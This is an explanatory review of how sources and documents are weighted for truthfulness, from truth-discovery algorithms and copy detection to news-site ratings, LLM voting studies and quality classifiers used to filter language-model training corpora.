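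The flight sites disagreed less than the stock sites, averaging 1.45 different values per item against 3.7, but their votes were less accurate. When more than half the sites agreed on a value, it was correct for 98% of stock items and only 88% of flight items. Copying made the flight votes less accurate. Li, Dong and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared data, and the two largest, with five and four sites, were only 71% and 53% accurate. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of the vote on flights from 86.4% to 92.7%. On stocks, where the largest group of copies had good data, the same change raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%.

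### Estimating truth and reliability together

Truth discovery, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) review in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, starts without knowing which claims are true or how accurate each source is. If one knew which claims were true, one could measure each source's accuracy and then give the better sources more weight.

The approach goes back to the statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate the error rates of clinicians without knowing the correct diagnoses. Their procedure starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority opinion. It then estimates how often each clinician gives each answer for each true condition, and uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each condition for each patient. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The calculation assumes that clinicians' errors are independent once the true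 condition is fixed.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, applied the idea to websites. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes how methods of this kind alternate between estimating the trustworthiness of sources and the belief in their claims. In TruthFinder, a site's trustworthiness is the average confidence of its claims. In the basic version, a claim's confidence is one minus the probability that all the sites making it are wrong, so two sites with a trustworthiness of 0.8 give a claim a confidence of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Because the formula treats the sites as independent, confidence rises quickly as more sites agree. Similar values, such as two nearly equal prices, also support each other. In tests by Li, Dong and colleagues, TruthFinder rated the stock sites 97% accurate on average, well above their real accuracy. It was right on 91.1% of the stock items,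 slightly better than plain voting, but on only 79.3% of the flight items, clearly worse than voting.

A small table from *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) shows how reweighting sources can help and how copying between them can make reweighting favor false answers. Five sources report where five computer scientists work. Source A is right about all five. D copies C, and E copies C with one change.

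| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

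Their basic formula gives a source with accuracy a the score ma/(1 − a), where m is the number of possible false values for each question. The probability of a value is the product of the scores of the sources that give it, divided by the sum of these products over all possible values. A value that no source gives counts as 1 in the sum. Here m is 5 and every source starts with an accuracy of 80%, so each source's initial score is 5 × 0.8/0.2 = 20.

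The calculation at first uses only A, B and C. In round one, two sources give MIT, so it scores 20 × 20 = 400, against 20 for Berkeley and a total of 4 for the four values that no source gives. MIT's probability is therefore 400/424, or 94%. Dewitt's and Halevy's correct employers get the same probability, and Bernstein's is close to 100%. The three answers for Carey tie at 20/63, or 32% each. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of its five answers, which is 83% for A, 65% for B and 47% for C.

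In round two, these accuracies give scores of 24.3, 9.3 and 4.5. This breaks the tie over Carey, which counting could not do, because UC Irvine gets 24.3 out of a total of 41.1, or 59%. Updating the accuracies again gives 88%, 65% and 41%, and the method has now identified the best source.

The table below compares this with the same two rounds on all five sources.

| Source | Actual accuracy | A to C, round one | A to C, round two | All five, round one | All five, round two |
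|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 83% | 88% | 42% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 65% | 65% | 22% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 47% | 41% | 98% | 100% |
| D | 40% | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| E | 20% | – | – | 78% | 80% |

C's mistakes about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy now each have three sources behind them and win in the first round. The method then raises its estimate of C's accuracy and lowers its estimate of A's, so it gives the same mistakes a higher probability in the second round. Plain voting also gets these three answers wrong, but reweighting assigns them probabilities close to 1 and ranks the sources incorrectly.

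### Detecting copies

Two good sources often agree because both are right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of copying. Agreement on a mistake is much stronger evidence, since there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and each question has five equally likely false answers. If the sources work independently, the probability that both give the true answer to a question is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both give the same false answer is 0.2 × 0.2/5 = 0.008. If one source copies 80% of its answers from the other, these probabilities become 0.768 and 0.162. Copying therefore makes a shared true answer only 1.2 times as likely, but a shared false answer about 20 times as likely.

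Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava combine this evidence over all the questions that two sources both answer, then count only the part of each vote that is probably independent. They update their estimates of copying, truth and accuracy together in every round. They stress that the method must allow for copying from the start, because otherwise a widely copied source can win the first round, and its shared mistakes then look like shared truths.

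They tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting found the correct list of authors for 71% of these. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A version that also treated similar author lists as partly supporting each other reached 89%. Large, widely copied stores were not necessarily better sources. A vote among only the ten stores the method identified as most copied was right 58% of the time.

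On the flight data, Li, Dong and colleagues found that a later version of the same method was right on 98.7% of items on average over a month, compared with 88.7% for voting. On the stock data, it was right on only 88.4%, compared with 92.2% for voting. This was because it treated numbers that differed slightly from the correct value as false, and so took agreement on them as a sign of copying.

Copying is harder to detect when a question has only two possible answers. In the example above, with one possible false value instead of five, a shared mistake is only about four times as likely if one source copied the other as if they worked independently. People who have never seen each other's work can also believe the same myth, so sites that independently say antibiotics shorten colds would look somewhat like copies of one another. Sites that do copy one another but share only true statements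 would hardly look like copies.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest test of truth discovery on the web is *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion web pages. Each fact was a triple such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The team then used these triples to estimate the accuracy of about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

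At this scale, the extraction programs introduce more errors than the pages contain. In one of the paper's examples, four pages correctly give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two do not mention it. But five extraction programs of varying quality return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The method therefore estimates source errors and extraction errors separately. It starts every site with an accuracy of 0.8 and repeats four steps: estimate which triples each page really contains, estimate which values are true, update the accuracy of the sites, and update the error rates of the extraction programs.

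The team checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because too many of the extracted facts were trivial, such as the films' language on a site about Hindi films. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, so the method found reliable sites that few others link to. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

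The method's accuracy depends on how much outside knowledge it starts with. When every site began with an assumed accuracy of 0.8, the average squared error of the method's probabilities was 0.105. When the team instead set the initial accuracies by comparison with Freebase, a public database of facts, the error fell to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, which may exaggerate the gain. The team also had no way to detect copying across billions of pages. Finally, the method handles only claims that fit a simple triple, such as a person's birthplace, which excludes most medical advice.

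### The symmetry problem

Starting every site at an accuracy of 0.8 assumes that sites are usually right, which the data can't show. Suppose three sites answer many yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If every true answer were reversed, the sites could publish exactly the same answers and be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The Dawid and Skene model shows this exactly. Let π be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", let a_i be the accuracy of source i, and let x_i be 1 if the source answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". If each source is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the probability of a set of answers is

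π Π a_i^x_i (1 − a_i)^(1 − x_i) + (1 − π) Π (1 − a_i)^x_i a_i^(1 − x_i).

Replacing π with 1 − π and every a_i with 1 − a_i swaps the two terms, so their total stays the same for every possible set of answers. No amount of this kind of data can therefore show which version is correct. More pages make the estimates more precise in both versions.

Researchers usually assume that sources are reliable enough for combining them to work. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava consider only "good" sources, which are more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. If there are five false values, a good source must be right more than one time in six. On a yes-or-no question, it must be right more than half the time. The assumption is reasonable for authors' names and flight times, but it fails on popular misconceptions, where a method better than counting sources is most needed.

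Checked answers can replace the assumption. If each source's accuracy is the same for all questions, a few checked answers are enough to tell which of the two versions is right. When Li, Dong and colleagues gave the methods each site's measured accuracy, every method beat voting on the flight data, and TruthFinder's score rose from 79.3% to 95.7%. They measured the accuracies on the test answers, so these results show the most that such knowledge could add. On the open web, though, accuracy varies by subject. A site that is reliable about films may be wrong about medicine, and if most sites share a medical error, checked facts about films won't reveal it. That would take checked answers in each subject where sources might share errors.

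Logic can reveal some errors without outside labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. If they accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so logic alone can't distinguish them from correct answers. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. This check finds fewer errors in models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

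### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the correct answer even when the majority is wrong. They ask people for their own answer and for the share of other people they think will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of people say that antibiotics shorten a cold and 40% say that they do not. Those who say "yes" expect 75% of people to agree with them. Those who say "no" know how common the myth is and expect 70% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 70% = 73%, but only 60% say it. "No" is more common than predicted, at 40% instead of 27%, so the method selects "no", which is correct.

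The method works when people reason correctly from their own evidence, agree on how likely each answer was before anyone had evidence, and know how votes would be divided if each answer were true. Their predictions of the vote are then averages over the possible situations, including the one where the favoured answer is false. The correct answer gets more votes in the situation where it is true than in the others, so its actual share exceeds the prediction, even if most people vote for a wrong one. In tests that included questions about American state capitals, the method made fewer errors than majority voting.

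The method therefore avoids the symmetry problem, but only by using information that votes alone do not contain. People's predictions of how others will vote reflect what they know about the link between evidence and truth. If the predictions are poor, the method can do worse than voting. Suppose 90% of people correctly say that viruses cause colds, 10% say that cold weather does, and everyone expects only 5% to blame the weather. The wrong answer is then "surprisingly popular" and wins. If everybody believes a myth and expects everybody else to believe it, no answer is more popular than predicted, so the method cannot detect the error.

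Training corpora also present a practical obstacle, because most web pages give an answer without predicting what other pages will say. Pages that debunk a myth are a partial exception, since a sentence such as "many people think antibiotics cure colds, but they don't" contains both an answer and a statement about other people's answers. But someone promoting a conspiracy theory can write the same kind of sentence, so a developer would still need a reason to trust the page.

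### Votes among language models

Language models are trained on overlapping data, so a vote among them is a useful test of the theory. Two 2026 studies seem to have opposite results.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that gains must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

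Voting helped somewhat. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of them. But if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain. The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the group as a whole has the answers.

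The other study, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), tested panels of four models from different companies, mostly on reasoning problems. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the study compared methods of choosing among them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer among the 12 was correct 36.7% of the time. The panel's preferred answer was correct 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those solutions. Agreement among the models was also a good sign that an answer could be trusted. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four models agreed on the answer to 85%, and 99.5% of those answers were correct.

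The most important difference is in how the models go wrong. Liu found an average correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families, so the models often failed on the same problems. By the formula above, four of them would count as only 1.7 independent sources. But the correlation only measures whether two models are both wrong, not whether they give the same wrong answer. In mathematics their wrong answers usually differed, because the competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a slip in a calculation can lead to almost any of them. Two models that solved the problem could therefore outvote two that failed. In the legal test there were only three wrong options, and one was often plausible enough to attract most of the models that hadn't learned the rule.

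Liu's other results support this explanation. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 3% of the questions in a graduate-level science test and 14.3% of those in a general knowledge test with ten options per question. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 77% of the time on the science test and 70% on the general knowledge test. Some of the shared science mistakes came from a habit all the models had learned, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

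The two studies also used different baselines. Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated answers from one model, which tend to repeat that model's mistakes, just as copies of a web page repeat its errors. Manrique and colleagues compared theirs with the best of 15 models, whose scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, but argues that one rarely knows in advance which member is strongest. A developer with a set of checked answers could find out by scoring each model on them.

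Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong.

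*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports an experiment in which checked answers did improve the combination. Three small models answered questions in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and a separate program learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers which model to trust in which circumstances. On 800 new questions, the program's average accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than the best single model's and 8.1 points higher than a majority vote's. As in the legal test, the majority vote was less accurate than the best model, here by 3.5 points. The program needed labels to combine the same three sets of answers more accurately than the best model answered alone.

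## Rating the source

Truth discovery needs some knowledge from outside the data to distinguish a reliable group of sources from an unreliable one. Source ratings are one way to supply it. Most raters concentrate on news, and many of the scores researchers use come from two American organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

### NewsGuard

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news and information sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria. For each one, a site gets either all the points or none.

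| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant amounts of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives details about them | 5 |

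A NewsGuard analyst reads the site, researches its owners and drafts an explanation of the score. If the site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the rating. The main cut-off is 60, and NewsGuard calls a site that scores below it unreliable. It does not score satire, or platforms where users publish with little vetting.

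The total combines accuracy with openness. A site that failed only the criteria on false content and responsible reporting would still score 60, which NewsGuard describes as "credible with exceptions". An accurate site that hid its owner, editor and writers, did not label its advertising, published no corrections and mixed opinion with news would score 50 and count as unreliable. Such cases are probably rare, because sites tend to fail related criteria together. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) tracked the database from 2019 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.9 between the results for false content and those for deceptive headlines.

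### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, asks reviewers to read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source. They score four things from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and combine them:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness.

In the organisation's example, a source with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45, which is "mixed" (4.5 to 6.4) on a six-level scale from "very high" to "very low". Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 9,850 live sources in July 2026. About half of the ratings it counts are "high" or "very high", a quarter are "mixed" and 13% are "low" or "very low".

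The score for failed fact-checks is mostly a count of uncorrected errors from the past five years, and ten or more give the worst score. The count isn't adjusted for how much a site publishes, so ten errors weigh as much against a site with 100,000 articles as against one with 100. The count also depends on whether anyone has checked the site. Reviewers add errors they find themselves, but a small site that no fact-checker has examined can easily keep a clean record.

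Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, but a developer who wants a truth label should use the factual reporting score, which is a better guide to accuracy. For the credibility rating, a source can get up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for political neutrality, up to two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. It loses points if it is in a country with little press freedom. A large, old, neutral outlet with only "mixed" factual reporting could get 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, and 6 is enough for "high credibility". A new, little-read outlet with "high" factual reporting and a strong political leaning would get 3 + 1 = 4, or "medium".

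### Revisions and the cut-off

NewsGuard promises only "periodic" updates, though its *Updates to Ratings* lists events that can trigger an immediate review, such as a new owner or a prominent error. In NewsWhip's *How NewsGuard monitors 8,000 websites to combat misinformation*, a company representative says the aim is at least one update a year. Lühring and colleagues found that NewsGuard did somewhat better than that, reviewing a site every 249 days on average, though a score changed only about every 570 days.

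Nearly a quarter of the sites NewsGuard has rated changed something to score higher. Some of those changes may have little to do with accuracy. Disclosing an owner or starting a corrections page is good practice, but it does not make the articles a site has already published more accurate.

Media Bias/Fact Check does not say how often it revises its ratings. It introduced its current method in January 2025 for new reviews and re-reviews, so a source it has not reviewed since then still has a rating from the older method.

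With a fixed cut-off, a small revision to a score can have a large effect. Lühring and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the links that politicians share, using versions of the NewsGuard database from different years. With the full 0–100 scores, the results barely changed. With a split at 60, the share of links from Germany's AfD party rated "untrustworthy" roughly doubled in the 2024 version, almost entirely because one large newspaper site, bild.de, had fallen below 60. A corpus filter with the same cut-off would add or drop a newspaper's whole archive whenever its score crossed 60. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the company's browser icon would show the exact score instead of a red or green mark.

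Ratings also describe a site as it is now, while a corpus contains pages from many years. NewsGuard's criterion on false content mainly covers falsehoods from recent months and older ones that the site still features. The invented parenting site from 2004 could have excellent editors and a good score today, and its old page about peanuts and antibiotics would get the same score.

### How far raters agree

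*Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022) reported a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Squaring this gives 0.66, so either set of scores accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough comparison. They collected six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.86 between sets. Raters mostly agree about which sites are the most and least reliable, but not always. On a scale from 0 to 1, the site Before It's News got 0.00 from NewsGuard and 0.42 from Media Bias/Fact Check. The Chicago Tribune got 0.92 from NewsGuard and 0.58 from a group of professional fact-checkers.

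Raters who rank sites similarly can still produce different blocklists. A cut-off of 0.60 would reject 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. The gap exists partly because the two groups chose different sites to rate.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues think the agreement suggests that the differences in quality are real. That is plausible, but raters can share errors just as web pages can. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates poorly, so those two were almost bound to agree. Media Bias/Fact Check takes most of its fact-checks from outside organisations, whose verdicts other raters can also read. Lin, Lasser and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all six sets would remain in their combined score.

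There are also no known correct ratings to check source ratings against. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard scores to study social media, notes that the scores measure credibility under the company's criteria and not the accuracy of individual articles. In a 2025 conference presentation, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, Lühring and colleagues described NewsGuard's database as the most comprehensive of its kind, but added that "we can't validate it". To validate it, someone would have to draw articles at random from rated sites and check their claims.

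In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. A language model compared each article with evidence from a web search and judged it factual, mixed or misleading, without knowing which site it came from. A simple decision tree then predicted each site's factual rating from the number of its articles in each class, and was right for 90% of the sites.

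Accuracy rose to 95% when recent articles counted for more. Each article got the weight

1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1),

so an article from the newest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from four years before counts a fifth. The improvement suggests that the ratings follow what a site has published lately. By this formula, a page from 2004 on a site that still publishes in 2026 would have a weight of 1/23.

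So the ratings seem to reflect what is in the articles, not just a site's reputation. But the test is not independent of the raters, because the search results used as evidence may include the same fact-checks that lowered a site's rating, and may favour outlets that raters already trust.

### Predicting scores for unrated sites

Hardly any websites have a rating. NewsGuard's database held 12,288 sources in September 2024, about 76% of them American. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges dozens of lists and covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. That is about one for every 1,500 domains in a single recent Common Crawl release, and the parenting site would probably not be rated.

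The cheapest way to extend the ratings is to ask a language model to rate each domain by its name. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models in which the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with experts' ratings. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned the same mistakes.

*CrediBench* uses evidence from the web itself. For each month, its developers turned a Common Crawl release into a map of 45 to 50 million domains, joined by more than a billion links. They then combined three signals:

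- **Text.** A language model converts up to six documents from each domain into a list of numbers that represents their content.
- **Links.** A graph neural network describes each domain by combining information from the domains linked to it, from those linked to these, and so on for three steps.
- **Time.** The system averages both descriptions over three months.

A final, smaller network learns to predict a credibility score from these descriptions. The developers trained and tested it on the combined scores of Lin, Lasser and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1. In a separate task, the system classified domains as credible or not credible, using 662,000 labels from other lists. The table gives the best results for December 2024.

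| Method | Average error in score | Correct credible-or-not labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Best earlier method | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

The developers report in their summary that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107, but 0.162 is the result for a language model given only the domain name. Compared with the best earlier method, error fell by about a quarter. An error of 0.107, roughly the difference between The Economist (0.93) and The Washington Post (0.82) in the combined ratings, is small enough to separate the top of the scale from the bottom. The worst prediction was off by about half the scale.

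The 85% needs more caution, because most of the labels have nothing to do with false claims.

| Type of label | Domains |
|---|---|
| Phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords, with legitimate sites for comparison) | about 649,000 |
| Malware | 31,540 |
| Misinformation (unreliable and reliable news sites) | 4,818 |
| Wikipedia editors' judgements of sources | 3,935 |

The misinformation lists make up about 0.7% of the total, or 1.3% with the Wikipedia judgements. (The rows add up to more than 662,000 because some domains appear on several lists.) A system could get nearly all of the 85% by recognising phishing. When the developers trained a version on phishing labels alone, it was right on 76.4% of the full test set, compared with 77.4% for the same version trained on everything. A version trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1%, worse than a constant guess. This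 shows that the two tasks are different, but not that the system is bad at spotting misinformation, since nearly all the test sites were phishing sites or their legitimate counterparts. For truth labels, the error on the 0–1 scale is the relevant figure, because it comes from ratings of news sites.

Predicted ratings also go out of date. Only 19% of the links in the three monthly maps appeared in all three. A model trained only on links from October's map was right about 73.0% of October's test domains but 47.5% of November's. When the model also used text, its accuracy barely fell, from 81.4% to 81.2%.

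CRED-1 takes the opposite approach. It is an open list of 2,672 doubtful domains, small enough to fit in a browser extension. Loth and colleagues built it from the Iffy index and a 2016 list of 825 domains, so about three quarters of its entries go back to Media Bias/Fact Check. Only eight of its domains count as reliable, so a developer could use it to flag bad sites but not to find good ones. Loth and colleagues warn that a domain missing from the list is unknown, not reliable. Only 1,235 of the domains are in the categories fake, conspiracy and unreliable, and most of the rest are "mixed", so a developer using the list to block sites would face a hard choice about whether to block those too.

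### What a source filter removes

Suppose a corpus holds 900 claims from well-rated sites, 5% of them false, and 100 claims from poorly rated sites, 40% of them false. Dropping the poorly rated sites removes 40 errors and 60 true statements. The share of false claims falls from 8.5% to 5%, and the 45 errors from the well-rated sites remain. The numbers are invented, but real sites differ in the same way. Lin, Lasser and colleagues point out that poor sites often republish good articles from agencies such as the Associated Press, so removing such a site also removes accurate reporting. The loss is small if the same article remains elsewhere in the corpus.

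*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the training corpus for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, first by source and then by subject. The developers were worried that Russian state media were filling the web, and through it language models, with falsehoods. They began with blocklists of propaganda domains that authorities in the European Union have banned, such as those on the list of Latvia's media regulator. This is an ordinary source filter in which a public body rates the sources. It can't catch a banned outlet's articles on a site that copies them, which is how the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites works.

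The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of them. A cluster's keywords might include "goal", "match" and "league". The team removed every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, which took out about 5% of the Russian documents.

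The finished corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all the distinct Macedonian text in the corpus (3.6 billion).

The second filter did not assess truth. A cluster about war would contain propaganda about Ukraine, reports by independent Russian-language journalists, articles that debunk the propaganda, and accounts of Napoleon's retreat from Moscow. A cluster with LGBT keywords could include health advice and legal information. Yet a Russian page that recommends antibiotics for colds would pass the filter. A model that learns about a war only from text in other languages may know less about how Russian speakers describe it, including those who oppose it. The developers could reply that the model can still learn history from its other 33 languages, and that nobody could have checked so many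 documents one by one.

The benchmark results also don't show whether the filter made the model more accurate. Bergmanis and colleagues compared the finished model with three others on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. To do that, researchers would need to train two models on the same corpus, one with the removed text and one without, and test both on the subjects concerned.

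### Unreliable sites in open corpora

Without a source filter, unreliable sites can supply a lot of text. In the best-known audit, from 2023, Schaul, Chen and Tiku of The Washington Post worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank about 15 million websites in C4 by how much text each supplied. The Russian state broadcaster RT came 65th and Breitbart, an American site with a low NewsGuard score, came 159th. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, while newer corpora such as Olmo 3's draw on many crawls and use quite different filters, so these ranks are a poor guide to current corpora. The audit also didn't measure how much of each site's text was false.

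The supply of text has changed since then, because many publishers now turn AI crawlers away, mostly through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

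A crawler that faced all of these blocks and obeyed them would keep 40% of the reputable sites and 91% of the misinformation sites, so the ratio of reputable to misinformation sites would fall by more than half. The real effect is smaller, since a site that blocks one crawler may admit another, and some developers pay publishers for their articles. Blocks also do not remove pages that developers have already copied. Older reporting therefore stays in corpora built from many past crawls, and the shift towards unreliable sites should be greatest for recent events.

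## Scoring the document: quality classifiers and correctness labels

Source ratings cover few websites and give every page on a site the same score. A quality classifier scores each page from its text, so it can rate anything a crawler has saved, including the 2004 health page on its unrated parenting site. Many developers of large models already run one over their web data. If accurate pages tended to score higher than inaccurate ones, these developers could use the scores they already have as truth labels for the whole corpus.

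### From examples to a threshold

To build a quality classifier, a developer has to decide what good text looks like. One way is to pick a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, and train a small model to tell it from a random sample of the crawl. Another is to have a large language model grade a sample of web pages, then train a much smaller model to imitate its grades, since the large model would take too long to read the whole crawl. The small model then scores every page, and the developer keeps the pages above some threshold.

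In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, following the published description. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The contrasting examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a page and turns the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. On new text, it told the two kinds apart about 92% of the time.

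Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a score measures. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good examples and crawled pages, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)],

where p_good(x) is how probable such a page is among the good examples and p_crawl(x) how probable it is in the crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl. Its score is 0.02/0.021, or 0.95. Another kind makes up 10% of both and scores only 0.5, although it is five times as common among the good examples. The classifier therefore favours pages that are unusual for the web, as well as pages that resemble the good examples. A false claim lowers the score only if it comes with wording that is rarer among the good examples than in the crawl. Changing "antibiotics shorten a cold"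 to "antibiotics do not shorten a cold" would probably make very little difference.

The threshold often depends on how much text the developer wants to keep. DataComp-LM (DCLM) keeps the top 10% of its pages. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives the cut-off as a score of about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lowest-scoring pages kept had an estimated probability of less than 2% of belonging with the good examples. Developers can also raise the threshold during training. The pipeline in *IMU-1* (2026) takes pages that DCLM's classifier has selected and rescores them with the classifier from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus. It requires a score above 2.75 out of 5 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second.

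### What three filters count as good

| | GPT-3 filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good text | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from popular Reddit posts | Pages that a large model, Llama 3 70B, grades highly for educational value | Instruction-and-answer data, and simple explanations from a Reddit forum |
| Small model | Logistic regression on words and short phrases | Text model with 110 million parameters | fastText, a fast word-based classifier |
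| Selection | Random draw that favours high scores | Usually 3 points or more out of 5 | Top 10% |

The three definitions would rate the same page differently. A long newspaper report resembles much of what the GPT-3 filter learned from, but it may teach too little for FineWeb-Edu and explain too little for DCLM. The health page would probably do better with the two newer filters, because it explains things simply to parents. None of the definitions covers whether the explanations are correct. The Reddit links are an indirect sign of approval, since a post needed at least three upvotes, but people also upvote things that are funny or infuriating.

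FineWeb-Edu's grading comes closest to judging content. Its prompt favors pages with "a high educational value" that would be useful for teaching schoolchildren, and a careful grader might mark down a plainly wrong lesson. However, the small model that scores the pages reads only 512 tokens at a time, and an average document in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* has about 1,000. Unless the developer scores such a page in several pieces, an error in its second half can't affect the result.

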